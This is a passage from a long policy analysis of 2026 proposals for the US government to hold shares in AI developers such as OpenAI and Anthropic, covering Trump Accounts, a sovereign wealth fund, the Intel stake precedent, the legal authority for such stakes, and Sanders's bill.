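Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that a government stake before the IPO could calm investors' worries about American regulation, but he expected it to cause trouble abroad. Other governments might demand similar stakes in exchange for access to their markets, and business customers in Europe and Asia might question whether a company partly owned by the US government could be neutral.

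The IPO can explain why OpenAI pressed the idea in 2026, but not why Altman first raised it in early 2025. The IPO also became less urgent. Altman said on 9 July that he didn't know whether OpenAI would go public that year, and by 12 September he had confirmed that it would not, saying concerns about AI safety made it an "ill-advised moment", as Fortune reported.

A third explanation is that OpenAI wanted to win favour with its regulators. The *FT* (2026) wrote that the company was seeking "to clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in from the Trump administration". The report came six days after OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Lutnick, one of the officials with whom Altman had discussed the stake, had reportedly warned Altman not to release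 the model without approval. The British magazine *Prospect* suggested that such a fund might be best understood as a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe".

The timing is suggestive but proves little, because the talks had begun long before anyone tried to delay GPT-5.6. The government also cleared the model for release a week after the report, with no stake agreed. If every developer gave 5%, the government would have no financial reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic or Google, but it might go easier on the whole industry. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned in NOTUS that officials could hesitate to enforce safety rules that would reduce the value of the government's investment. A federal stake would help OpenAI less with problems outside the federal government, such as the investigation by 42 state attorneys general.

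Jonathan Hillman, who tracks government shareholdings at the Council on Foreign Relations, has called a stake in OpenAI closer to political insurance than industrial policy. He thinks government investment makes most sense in industries that are strategically important and short of private capital. AI is strategically important, but OpenAI, which has announced a $122 billion funding round, does not obviously lack capital.

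### The bailout argument

Some of OpenAI's critics think Altman wants protection from failure. They argue that a government that owns part of a company is more willing to step in if the company is failing, because a collapse would embarrass the government and lose it money. Lenders and customers may also offer the company better terms or longer contracts because they expect Washington to support it, which would benefit the company even if it never needs a rescue.

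OpenAI's finances lend the critics some support. In internal documents, the company projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, including $14 billion in 2026, according to Lichtenberg, who called a stake in companies losing so much "a bailout in a blazer". PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026), an analyst note, says the company had missed several monthly revenue targets and had $1.15 trillion in infrastructure obligations. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 but hoped to triple that in 2026, according to The Decoder.

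Mallaby believes that OpenAI is in financial trouble and that Altman wants the government as his "chief salesperson". He said the company had raised only about a third of the $122 billion announced in March. The conditional part of Amazon's investment explains some of the gap, but excluding it still leaves $87 billion of the announced total, and he did not break down the rest of the gap. Patterson, his co-host, thought OpenAI had plenty of access to capital.

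Altman has publicly rejected the idea of a bailout. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" for the company's borrowing and then retracted the word, he wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. One would expect him to say this whether or not he wanted a bailout, but it would make a later request for help more embarrassing.

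A donated 5% stake would give the government only a weak financial incentive to rescue OpenAI. The most the government could lose is $42.6 billion, on shares that cost it nothing, while OpenAI's infrastructure obligations are 27 times that amount. Shareholders are also paid last when a company fails. By the time OpenAI needed a rescue, its shares would already have lost most of their value, leaving little of the government's investment to save.

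In past American rescues, the government acquired its shares as part of the rescue. It ended up with about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis, as Patterson recalled, and had owned no shares in either company before. It stepped in because it feared what their collapse would do to the rest of the economy. OpenAI's debts and contracts could create a similar fear whether or not the government owned shares in it. But rival laboratories could take over many of its customers, which is a reason to let it fail. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, gave that reason in November 2025 when he ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies.

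Intel is better evidence for the critics. After the government took its stake in the chipmaker, Lutnick called technology executives, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to urge them to use Intel as a supplier, according to a New York Times report that Mallaby described. The government had invested because it wanted an American chipmaker to succeed, so it might have made those calls without owning shares. Even so, such calls take little effort, and owning shares gives officials a reason to make them.

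A small donated stake would therefore probably do more to win OpenAI favours of that kind than to secure a rescue costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The risk of favouritism would be greatest if OpenAI gave shares and its rivals refused, because the fund could then lose money whenever a rival took OpenAI's customers. If the fund owned 5% of every leading developer, gains on the rival could offset that loss.

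## Two cabinet plans for using the shares

Bessent wanted to use AI shares to fund investment accounts called Trump Accounts. His plan would benefit up to 72 million children, each with their own account. Under Lutnick's plan for a sovereign wealth fund, the government would keep the shares and could decide later who got the money.

The people who described the disagreement to Semafor in June did not give either secretary's reasons. It may have been partly about which department would control the shares, because the Treasury runs Trump Accounts and Lutnick was already discussing a different kind of government fund. The two secretaries had also taken different sides in earlier disputes over AI policy. OpenAI would apparently have accepted either plan. Altman's first version combined them, and Axios reported in July that the company's 5% might go into Trump Accounts "or some other vehicle".

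### How Trump Accounts work

Congress created the accounts in the tax law of July 2025. A Trump Account is a kind of individual retirement account (IRA), the standard American tax-favoured account for retirement savings, with special rules that apply until the end of the year in which the child turns 17. To qualify, a child must have a Social Security number and be under 18 at the end of the year in which someone applies, according to *Notice of intent to issue regulations with respect to section 530A* (2025) from the IRS, the federal tax agency. The government deposits $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose family asks for it. Older children can have an account but don't get the deposit.

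Family, friends and employers can contribute a combined total of up to $5,000 a year to a child's account, of which up to $2,500 can come from an employer. Gifts from governments and charities don't count towards that limit. These gifts must go to a class of children, such as everyone with an account or everyone born in certain years, and each child in the class must receive the same amount. The family of the computer maker Michael Dell is using this provision to give $250 each to children aged 10 and under, according to the accountancy training company Western CPE. The federal government can make such gifts too, so existing law would have given Bessent a way to divide the cash from selling AI shares equally among children.

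Nobody can take money out before 1 January of the year in which the child turns 18, even in hardship. After that, under the normal IRA rules, the owner pays income tax on withdrawals, plus an extra 10% tax before the age of 59½ unless an exception applies, such as paying for higher education or a first home. Because families pay no tax on a government or charitable gift when it arrives, the whole gift is taxable when withdrawn.

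A 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, would have come to about $590 for each of 72 million children. At an assumed return of 7% a year, a newborn's share would grow to about $2,000 in 18 years, before tax and inflation. A 17-year-old would have little more than $590 when withdrawals opened the following January.

The plan would also have missed most children if the government had carried it out in June. Just over six million children, about one in twelve, had signed up when the accounts launched on 4 July, according to Semafor. The Treasury later fixed this by automatically creating accounts for more than 60 million children, Brown reported in October in *Bessent compares Trump Accounts to the GI Bill* (2026).

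### Whether an account could hold shares in one company

Under the rules in force in June, Trump accounts could not take the shares. The accounts are a type of IRA, and IRAs accept new contributions only in cash. Until the year the child turns 18, that cash has to go into a fund that tracks the S&P 500 or another broad index of mainly American companies. The fund can't charge more than 0.1% a year or use borrowed money to magnify its returns. The IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026) confirms that the law excludes any index limited to one industry, so a fund made up only of AI companies would not have qualified either.

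The government would therefore have had to sell OpenAI's shares and put the proceeds into index funds. Children would have owned small stakes in several hundred companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft but not OpenAI. Like the diversified fund in OpenAI's April paper, these investments would have been safer but would have missed most of any gain from OpenAI's success.

The Treasury soon changed the rules, apparently with SpaceX rather than OpenAI in mind. On 2 July it announced in *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) that it would accept large gifts of "readily tradable public company stock" for the accounts. Semafor had already reported that Musk was in talks to make such a gift. Western CPE assumed that the Treasury would sell the donated shares and buy index funds with the money, which was a sensible reading of the law at the time.

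The temporary regulations that the Treasury issued in late September instead let accounts hold the donated shares themselves, according to *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026). Families can't refuse the shares. Even if they think the company is in trouble, they generally can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first. If the account's trustee sells too early, it has to buy back the same number of shares.

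The Treasury justified the holding period by arguing that donors hope families will feel they have "a stake in the fate of the corporation". Trump made a similar argument on Air Force One, saying that people would like AI better if they benefited from it. The donors' hope also helps explain why they might prefer this arrangement to giving cash, since a child with an index fund has no particular reason to care about SpaceX.

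The new rules may not survive in court. Congress allowed an account's funds to be invested only in eligible index funds. The Treasury argues that nobody uses account funds to buy donated stock. Jane Ditelberg, chief tax strategist at Northern Trust, thought a judge could still treat the duty to hold the shares as an investment decision. Courts have also owed less deference to agencies' readings of the law since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling. The Treasury's argument works when the shares arrive but looks weaker for the five-year holding period that follows.

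Even if the rules stand, they wouldn't help with OpenAI's shares, because OpenAI was still private in December 2026. It would have to go public first, or the government would have to sell the shares privately or loosen the rules again. SpaceX has qualified as a public company since June, and Anthropic since its November IPO. A company would also have to show that its gift was charitable. American tax law generally doesn't treat a payment as charity if the giver gets something in return, which could be a problem for a company that gave up shares as part of a bargain with the administration.

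Individual donors have been more interested in Trump Accounts than AI companies were in a government stake. In July, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband pledged one SpaceX share each to more than two million children. In October, Musk promised one to every child in the country. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that by 30 November the promise had become two shares for every active account, from SpaceX and Musk together. If all of the roughly 60 million accounts were active, that would take about 120 million shares, or just under 1% of the company. Two shares were worth about $290 at the mid-October price.

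Bessent said on 20 November that one of Anthropic's seven co-founders would make a large gift to Trump accounts in the coming weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026). He didn't name the founder or give an amount, as EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026) noted, and the gift may not be in shares.

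By December, these pledges were the closest anyone had come to carrying out Bessent's plan, although the federal government would own none of the shares. But if SpaceX issues new shares for its part of the gift, it will dilute its shareholders to give the public a stake in a company that develops AI, which is much of what Altman had been proposing.

### Lutnick's fund and the debt problem

Trump had already tried to set up a sovereign wealth fund. In an executive order of 3 February 2025, he gave Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick 90 days to produce a plan covering its funding, investments, management and any need for new legislation. A year later, only one of them still favoured using such a fund for AI shares. Semafor reported that officials abandoned the broader idea during 2025 because of concerns about the national debt.

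The federal debt is a serious objection to an ordinary fund. Norway and Alaska invest money from oil, but the federal government spends more than it collects, so it would have to borrow whatever it put into a fund. If it borrowed at 4.5% and the investments earned 7%, taxpayers would gain, but they would still owe the money after a bad decade for shares. A government that wants to take that risk also has to explain why it isn't using any spare money to reduce its debt.

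Donated shares largely avoid this problem because the government doesn't have to borrow to get them. That may be why Lutnick could revive the idea for AI. The government could still sell the shares to pay off some debt, but $42.6 billion is only about 0.1% of the more than $38 trillion it owes. Congress might be a bigger obstacle. A permanent fund with rules about payments would probably need votes from senators like Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who called the proposal for AI stakes a "head-scratcher".

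Lutnick has also discussed a "national and economic security fund" to hold the investments that Japan ($550 billion) and South Korea ($350 billion) promised in their trade deals with the United States. The two governments are supplying that money for strategic industries, and their deals entitle them to part of the returns. Semafor did not report that Lutnick wanted to put AI shares in the fund. If the fund also held AI shares for the public, it would need separate accounts, at least, so that officials couldn't use the public's gains to cover losses on other investments, such as a shipyard.

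### How the two plans compare

Semafor gave few details of Lutnick's plan, so the right-hand column below describes how such a fund would normally work.

| | Trump Accounts | Sovereign wealth fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the investment | The child | The federal government |
| Who votes the shares | Index fund managers, or probably the parent or trustee if the account holds the shares | The officials who run the fund, unless the stake is passive |
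| Who benefits | People under 18 | Anyone the law names, possibly every household |
| When people are paid | From the year they turn 18 | As soon as the fund has cash to distribute |

Voting rights matter most to the companies. If millions of children held 5% of OpenAI between them, no official could use the shares to pressure its board. A fund with 5% of the votes couldn't outvote the other large shareholders, but it would make the government one of them. A company worried about political interference should therefore prefer Bessent's plan, while someone who wants the public to have a say in how AI companies behave should prefer Lutnick's, as long as the shares carry votes.

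As compensation for losing work to AI, Bessent's plan has an obvious gap because it leaves out every adult. A 45-year-old who lost her job would get nothing except through her children's accounts, which she couldn't draw on. A 19-year-old looking for a first job would be too old to qualify. Lutnick's fund could pay both, but the sums would be very small unless the stake was far larger than 5%.

The accounts would protect the money from politicians better than a public fund would. Once a child owns an investment, Congress can change how it taxes withdrawals, but taking the investment back would be legally difficult and very unpopular. Politicians can reconsider a public fund's payments every year, as Alaska's politicians have done. A president could also time the cheques for an election or direct the fund's money to favoured companies. Under Bessent's plan, the political decisions would come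 mostly at the start, when the government chose which children to include and when to sell any shares it wasn't passing on.

### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic published its own proposals on 10 June, a week before Semafor described the disagreement in the cabinet. Anthropic (2026) grouped them by how badly AI might disrupt employment, with sets for unemployment of around 5%, around 10% and above any historical peak. The mildest scenario was close to the actual rate of 4.3% (Fortune, 2026).

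For that mildest scenario, Anthropic called for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people assets in advance instead of taxing and redistributing income later. It wanted the government to make the existing children's accounts permanent and extend them to young adults, to workers in the jobs most exposed to AI and eventually to everyone of working age. Owners could withdraw money for retraining or moving house. These changes would fill much of the gap that Bessent's plan leaves for adults.

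Anthropic also wanted more ways to fund the accounts, "including with equity in AI companies". Its summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, noted that the accounts could hold only index funds at the time and proposed letting them hold other assets. It did not explain whether companies would donate the equity or the government would buy it, and it did not offer any of Anthropic's own.

Anthropic mentions sovereign wealth funds only in its framework's most extreme scenario, in a list of possibilities that also includes basic income and partial worker ownership of AI businesses. The "digital dividend" that the press attributed to Anthropic is in the same part of the framework. Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario. Its position was therefore much closer to Bessent's than to Lutnick's, and Semafor's remark that it had "flicked at" both kinds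 of vehicle suggests that it treated them more equally than it did.

Anthropic also conceded in the framework that the accounts grow slowly and can't make up for a permanent job loss that happens soon, which is a good argument against relying on them. It therefore wanted to start them early, and to combine them with unemployment insurance and other income support if conditions got worse. Neither cabinet plan, as Semafor described it, included anything of that kind.

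### The no-dividends objection

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor not to expect AI companies to pay "dividends in any normal sense for a very long time", and asked what an equity stake would mean in that case. The companies are spending their money on computers and research.

Households could wait many years for dividends, as shareholders in earlier technology companies did. Google went public in 2004 and its parent company paid its first dividend in 2024, so a household promised a yearly cheque from those dividends would have waited 20 years for the first one. Meta listed in 2012 and also paid its first dividend in 2024.

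A fund could sell some of its shares instead. A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at the IPO price, and selling 4% of it in the first year would raise $3 billion, or about $9 for each American. The market could probably absorb that, since investors had just bought about $93.5 billion of stock in the IPO. The share price would have to rise by about 4.2% a year for the remaining shares to be worth as much as the original holding, or 6.8% if inflation were 2.5%. Shares often rise that much over long periods, but those of a single company might not.

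The public's stake would shrink even if the share price rose fast enough. After 25 years of such sales, the fund would own 1.8% of Anthropic instead of 5%, before any dilution from new shares. Payments would also fall whenever the share price did, unless the fund averaged its value over several years, as Alaska does. Regular sales therefore answer Rinehart's objection for a listed company, but the fund would slowly give up its stake.

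Rich founders often borrow against their shares instead of selling them, and a fund could try the same. If it borrowed $3 billion a year at 5% interest to pay households, it would owe about $38 billion after ten years. If Anthropic were then worth half its IPO valuation, the debt would slightly exceed the value of the whole stake. The government can already borrow more cheaply by selling Treasury bonds. Borrowing against the shares would amount to paying households with government debt, so it would not resolve the concern about debt that had led officials to drop the idea.

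The remaining option is to hold the shares and wait for them to grow. This doesn't help anyone who needs money now, and it leaves the public exposed if the companies turn out to be worth much less than investors paid in 2026. It suits Bessent's plan far better than Lutnick's, because a young child can't withdraw anything for many years anyway. A child born in 2004 who had been given Google shares at the IPO could have sold them at age 18 for many times their original price, two years before the company paid its first dividend.

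## The Intel stake and the legal route for an AI stake

Bessent's and Lutnick's plans both assumed that the government could lawfully obtain the shares. Trump's usual example was Intel, in which the Commerce Department took a roughly 10% stake in August 2025. But the government got those shares in exchange for federal money, whereas OpenAI was proposing a gift. Existing law may let a cabinet department accept such a gift without approval from Congress, but it does not let the department send the proceeds to households.

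### How the Intel deal worked

Intel had won two awards under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and neither gave the government any shares. One was for building factories, and the other was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for military and intelligence use.

The new agreement, dated 22 August 2025, covered the money Intel had not yet received. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), Commerce would quickly pay the remaining $5.695 billion for the factories, and the government would pay $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave on that programme's existing terms. In return for the total of $8.87 billion, Intel would issue 433.3 million shares, which works out to the announced price of $20.47 each. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion that month, or $25 each, so the government got a discount of about a fifth.

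The usual figure for the stake, 9.9%, is the number of new shares divided by the number that existed before the deal. The new shares made up about 9% of the total after the deal.

Intel put 158.7 million of the shares into escrow, where they stay until the government makes the Secure Enclave payments. If the programme ends with some of that money unpaid, the government gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for free and Intel cancels the rest.

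The government also received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. This discourages Intel from selling its factories, because a sale would let the government buy shares cheaply at the other shareholders' expense.

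The government has no board seat at Intel and no right to inside information (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against any the board doesn't recommend. It can vote freely on only a few matters, such as a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government.

A passive stake like this still affects who controls the company. If every shareholder votes and the government's 9% always backs the board, opponents need about 55% of the other votes to win, instead of just over half. The chief executive of an AI company might therefore welcome a government shareholder on Intel's terms.

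Commerce also dropped some conditions on Intel's factory award. According to a second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for 27 August, Intel no longer had to meet construction milestones before each payment or share some of the cash from successful projects. Taxpayers therefore gave up some protection in return for the shares, even though Congress had already provided the money.

### Trump's $60 billion figure

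Stan reported that Trump told TIME on 28 September 2026 that the Intel stake had made the government about "$60 billion". *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) gave Intel's closing price on 6 November as $56.28. At that price, the stake's 433.3 million shares were worth $24.4 billion, or $15.5 billion more than the $8.87 billion the government had paid or promised. That gain is about a quarter of the figure Trump gave, and comes to about $46 per American.

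Trump's number most likely comes from Intel's record close of $140.94 on 22 June, when the whole stake was worth $61 billion. After subtracting the cost, the gain was $52 billion. A gain of $60 billion would have required a share price of about $159. Trump may count the full value as profit because he maintains that the government paid nothing. By late July, the stake's value had fallen to $42 billion, according to Roytburg.

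The government couldn't have sold its Intel shares at the June peak because its agreement with the company barred it from transferring them until after 27 August 2026. Since then it has been able to sell only through large offerings to many investors. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so holding the shares brings in no cash.

The gain also does not show that the government is good at picking investments. Nvidia bought Intel shares at $23.28 in a deal that closed in December 2025, and by 6 November its $5 billion investment was worth $12 billion. Both investors gained from a boom in chip shares that later reversed, with Intel's shares losing 60% of their value between June and November.

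### The pressure on Intel's board

The Intel deal is also a poor example of a company voluntarily giving the government a stake. On 7 August 2025, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later, and Intel agreed to the deal within two weeks.

Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's notes of the call. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said that "rejection will have consequences" he couldn't predict. These quotations come from court documents that WIRED obtained and Stan (2026) described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. Minutes show that Intel's directors found the proposed terms unattractive two days before they approved the deal.

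The documents emerged in a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, against the board and the Commerce Department. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, alleges that the directors gave in to extortion and received nothing meaningful for the shares, because the government already owed Intel the money or had agreed to pay it. He quotes Trump's boast that he paid "zero" for Intel. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the factory money.

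Intel's notes are good evidence of pressure because someone at the company wrote them before there was any lawsuit. The claim that Intel got nothing is weaker. The company received $5.695 billion within days and no longer had to meet the construction milestones. That relief had some value even if Intel would have met most of them. It is harder to say whether all this was worth 433.3 million shares. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department moved the case from a Delaware state court to a federal one in April 2026. A judge was due to hear arguments on 10 December.

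### The government's other holdings

The administration has used several other arrangements. The Defense Department bought 15% of MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, for $400 million. At US Steel, the government has a golden share, which it demanded as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share carries no claim on the company's profits.

The government takes a share of revenue from Nvidia. Trump announced in December 2025 that the company could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the sales. This resembles Alaska's oil royalty more closely than any shareholding does, because the government gets paid whenever Nvidia makes a sale. It also raises a legal problem, since the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports and a president presumably has no greater power to do so.

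Published counts of the government's holdings vary widely. Reason (2025) counted more than a dozen companies in December 2025, and Roytburg counted 30 "equity or quasi-equity deals" in July 2026, with a total investment of $26.7 billion. New deals account for part of the difference. But nine of the 30 were quantum-computing deals that Commerce announced in a single week, and some of those were closer to outline terms than signed contracts.

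The number can fall further if warrants and special rights are left out. Many of the investments are warrants attached to government loans, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy*, so the government may not own any shares yet. The government has special rights in US Steel but no investment in it. The government publishes no complete list that would settle the number. Roytburg's breakdown by agency adds up to 32 deals instead of 30, perhaps because two agencies shared some of them.

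### Why Intel is an imperfect model for AI

Estrada (2026) reported in *Trump's new corporate playbook* that Trump's leverage over Intel came largely from grants the government had promised but not delivered. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable grants pending. The government could offer them contracts or easier regulation, but exchanging those for shares would be harder to defend than exchanging a subsidy.

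The AI companies' valuations are also far higher than Intel's. The $8.87 billion that bought about 9% of Intel would have bought 1% of OpenAI at its March valuation, or 0.6% of Anthropic at its IPO price. Buying 10% of both companies would have cost about $235 billion, nearly nine times what the administration had invested in all 30 of its deals. A purchase on that scale would need a large appropriation from Congress, which helps explain why the June talks centred on donated shares.

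High valuations make small stakes worth having. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, the same figure Trump gave for Intel. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached a $1 trillion valuation at the time.

Intel was also losing ground to competitors and needed money for factories that the government wanted built in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, were leaders in their field and had just raised very large sums from private investors. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* argues that AI stakes would be the first the federal government had taken in an industry's most dominant firms, and that they could protect those firms from competition. The concern about competition is serious if only one or two developers take part.

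Some of Intel's warnings to shareholders would also apply to AI companies. Intel made 76% of its sales outside the United States and warned that having the US government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign-subsidy laws and other restrictions abroad. It also disclosed that the Commerce Department could change the agreement without Intel's consent to comply with future federal laws. So if an AI company accepted the government as a passive shareholder under Trump, a later Congress could make the stake less passive.

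### What the government could do without Congress

The administration had released no details of an AI stake by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), so it had not had to name a legal basis for one. The legal basis depends on whether a company gives or sells its shares to the government, and on what the government then does with them.

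| Step | Main legal rule | Could the executive act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept donated shares | A department needs a statute that lets it take gifts | Arguably, if the gift helps the department's work |
| Buy shares | A department needs both legal authority and money from Congress | Disputed |
| Sell donated shares | The proceeds must go into the Treasury | Probably |
| Create a federal corporation to run a fund | Congress must specifically authorise it | No |
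| Pay households | Congress must appropriate the money | No |

**Accepting a gift.** Federal agencies generally can't accept gifts for their own use unless a statute allows it, because gifts would let them escape Congress's control over their budgets. For the Commerce Department, 15 U.S.C. § 1522 allows the secretary to "accept, hold, administer, and utilize" gifts of property to help the department do its work. The Treasury has a similar power under 31 U.S.C. § 321(d). Shares are property, so Lutnick or Bessent could argue that he needed no new law to accept them.

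That argument is weakest on the purpose of the gift. Commerce promotes American industry and technology, and a lawyer could probably connect an AI stake to that work, but a fund that pays every household would be much harder to connect. Bessent might have a better case if a company gave shares to support Trump Accounts, because the Treasury runs them.

A separate statute, 31 U.S.C. § 3113, lets the Treasury accept donated shares, but only if it sells them and uses the proceeds to pay down the national debt. This is the clearest authority for such a donation, but using it would defeat the purpose of the AI plan, since the public would end up with neither the shares nor a payment.

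Under 31 U.S.C. § 9102, a federal agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. This limit probably would not prevent a small passive stake, because owning 5% of OpenAI would not make the company an arm of the government. It would prevent Lutnick from setting up a federal corporation to run a sovereign wealth fund without such a law. Alaska uses a state corporation to manage its own fund. Trump's 2025 order to plan a federal fund could not provide the required authorisation.

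Paisner argues more broadly in his lawsuit that only Congress can make the government a part-owner of a listed company, and that it has passed no law allowing the Intel stake. Intel warned investors that a court or a later administration could find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". A ruling for Paisner would threaten other stakes that Commerce obtained in exchange for subsidies. It would threaten a donated stake less, because the department could cite its gift statute, but a judge who thought ownership needed explicit approval from Congress might not accept a general law about gifts.

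Congress has clearly given a few agencies the power to invest in companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, by a former defence official, names two: the International Development Finance Corporation, which Congress created mainly to invest in developing countries, and the Small Business Administration. Neither is an obvious buyer of OpenAI shares. The dispute is over the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments, which have relied on laws that previous administrations used for grants, loans and purchases to take stakes in companies.

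One of these laws is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for securing military supplies. Section 303 lets the president "make provision" for buying industrial resources, which include services, and for developing production capacity. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, considers the best argument for using the act, which is that the Defense Department makes such provision when it supplies capital in return for shares. Press thinks the argument probably fails, because Congress originally wrote the phrase for supply contracts and had a separate part of the act for taking property.

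Even if a court accepted that reading, the president would have to certify that American industry could not otherwise be expected to supply what the country needed in time. That seems hard to certify for an AI developer that had just announced a $122 billion funding round. Congress must also approve spending above $50 million, although the president can waive the procedural requirements to prevent a shortage.

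Press notes that the White House budget office asked Congress to authorize the Defense Department to take equity stakes, which is evidence that the department did not already have that authority. Congress did not grant the request. In December 2025 Congress also listed the ways the department could spend its Industrial Base Fund, another source of money for stakes, and did not include buying shares. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would let a single Pentagon office take stakes, but would limit the amounts and the industries.

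Commerce seems to be relying on a different legal theory for its newer deals. The CHIPS Act lets it use "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the normal rules for contracts and grants. The Cato Institute thinks this is the department's basis for taking both shares and a royalty from SandboxAQ, which develops AI and quantum technology. That deal suggests Commerce might try to use the same law for a larger AI developer. But the act is meant to support chipmaking, and its funds are far too small to buy 5% of OpenAI at market price.

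**Paying households.** The Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation by Congress. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act, 31 U.S.C. § 3302(b), reinforces this by requiring officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury. The act refers to money, so it would not obviously apply to donated shares until they paid a dividend or the government sold them.

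The gift statutes provide a partial exception. Proceeds from a gift go into a separate Treasury fund, and the secretary can spend them without a new appropriation, but only on the department's work. A yearly payment to every household isn't the Commerce Department's work by any ordinary reading. The law allows the federal government to make deposits into Trump Accounts but doesn't provide the money for them. Bessent's plan would also have needed an appropriation, unless the Treasury could treat the deposits as its own work under its gift statute.

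Legal doubts might not stop the administration, because few people can sue. A taxpayer who objects to the government's investments usually hasn't suffered the kind of individual harm that courts require. Press suggests that competitors might be able to sue. If the government owned part of OpenAI and then gave it a federal contract, Anthropic or Google could challenge the award on the grounds that the government had a financial interest in the winner.

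### What the companies' directors could approve

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in good faith and in the interests of the company and its shareholders. State law also lets companies make donations for the public welfare. In the leading case, *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware court upheld a company's gift of stock to a charitable foundation because the amount was reasonable. The gift was worth $528,000, or less than 3% of the company's income that year. A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth $42.6 billion, more than three times its 2025 revenue.

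The two AI companies have an advantage over Intel here, because both are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A director could reasonably argue that spreading the gains from AI serves that purpose. The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest, so it is uncertain whether the argument could justify a gift of this size.

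Delaware also requires a company to receive something for newly issued shares, although the legal minimum can be trivial. Intel cannot issue shares for less than their par value of a tenth of a cent each, so the minimum price for all 433.3 million would have been about $433,000. Paying that minimum would make the shares valid, but it would not show that the directors had made a sensible bargain.

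Shareholders might not get a vote on a government stake. Directors can normally issue new shares if the company's charter already authorises enough of them, and Intel closed its deal without a shareholder vote five days after its board approved it. Nasdaq generally requires a vote before a listed company privately issues shares equal to 20% or more of its existing stock at a discount, and a 5% gift would fall well below that threshold. Large investors in a private company like OpenAI may have a contractual right to block new shares.

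A board could protect itself by showing that the company got something valuable in return, such as contracts or protection from a damaging law. But the more clearly it showed this, the less the transfer would look like a gift. That would weaken the department's authority to accept the shares and give rivals better grounds to complain that OpenAI had bought favourable treatment.

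## Sanders's and Bannon's demands for half the shares

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who calls himself a democratic socialist, would make AI companies give half their shares to a public fund, regardless of their directors' wishes or their charters' rules on issuing stock. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wanted the government to take half. Sanders's plan is much easier to check than Bannon's or the administration's because he published a full legal text.

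### From the speech to the bill

Sanders announced the plan on 1 June, three days before NOTUS reported the share talks. In a Senate speech, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (Sanders, 2026), he said he would introduce the legislation "in the coming weeks". Early coverage by Fortune (2026) presented the plan as a way for every American to own a piece of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sanders had not yet introduced a bill when Trump discussed government stakes on 5 June.

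Roll Call (2026) reported that Sanders released the text on 18 June. In the speech, he had promised the government "equal representation" on each company's board, but the text calls for as many seats as the fund's shares can win, which could be more than half. The text also adds a requirement that companies separate their AI businesses from everything else they do.

### Which companies would pay, and how

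The U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, AI models or advanced robotics. A model counts if its developer trained it with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a level the largest models passed in 2023. Nvidia would qualify as a chipmaker, and Intel probably would too. The bill's loose definition of robotics might also cover makers of self-driving tractors.

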